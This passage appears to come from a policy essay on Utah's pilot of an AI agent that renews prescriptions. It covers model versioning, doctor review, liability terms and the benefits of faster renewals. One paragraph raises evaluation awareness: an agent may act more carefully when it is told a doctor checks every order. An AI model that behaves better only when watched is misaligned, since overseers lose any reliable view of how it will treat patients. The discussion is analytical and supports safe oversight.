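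The developer must also know when the system has changed. If it rents its model from another company, the supplier could replace the model without warning, so the licence should name a fixed version. Changes that remove a drug or hand more cases to doctors could go ahead immediately, but someone should still check that the doctors can cope with the extra work.

### Who bears the risk of waiting

Supervision cannot fully solve evaluation awareness. If an agent's instructions say a doctor will check every order, it may be more careful than it will be later. The instructions should therefore stay the same when the review changes. If the agent then hands over fewer requests of the same kind, it should go back to the first phase until someone can explain the difference.

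The early patients also run a risk for the benefit of later ones. In Utah, a doctor checks each order for the very first patients before it goes out, so the most exposed are the first patients after that check ends. They need to know that they are taking part, and to have a remedy if something goes wrong. Doctronic must tell them that they are dealing with an AI, and a licensed doctor's name is on every prescription. But Doctronic's terms of service stated that it could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office objected to these terms in May 2026. According to its FAQ, companies in its pilots may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must insure themselves against it.

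Waiting also harms patients. The office cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medication as prescribed, and a survey in which 22.1 percent of Utah adults had no primary care provider. A new patient there may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The office also rightly notes that in many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of renewals with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without the prescriber's approval. An AI should be compared with these existing practices, not with an ideal doctor who has ample time.

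Faster renewals could prevent far fewer than 125,000 deaths a year, though. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, including being unable to afford the drug. Utah has about 1 percent of the American population, so a renewal service that removed all of those difficulties would prevent fewer than 400 deaths a year there, and a real one would probably prevent far fewer.

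Patients can get most of the benefit while a doctor still approves each order. Someone who has run out of lisinopril can already use Doctronic's service this way at any hour. The harm from delay is therefore a strong argument against suspending the pilot, but a weaker one for ending that review early. Autonomy mainly saves doctors' time. If a review takes two minutes, one doctor can check about 240 renewals in an eight-hour day, which is easily enough for a small pilot. A service with a million renewals a month would need about 200 doctors reviewing full time, which a state short of doctors could not spare. By then, though, the service would have far more than 250 reviewed cases in each drug group to help judge whether the agent still needs a doctor's review.
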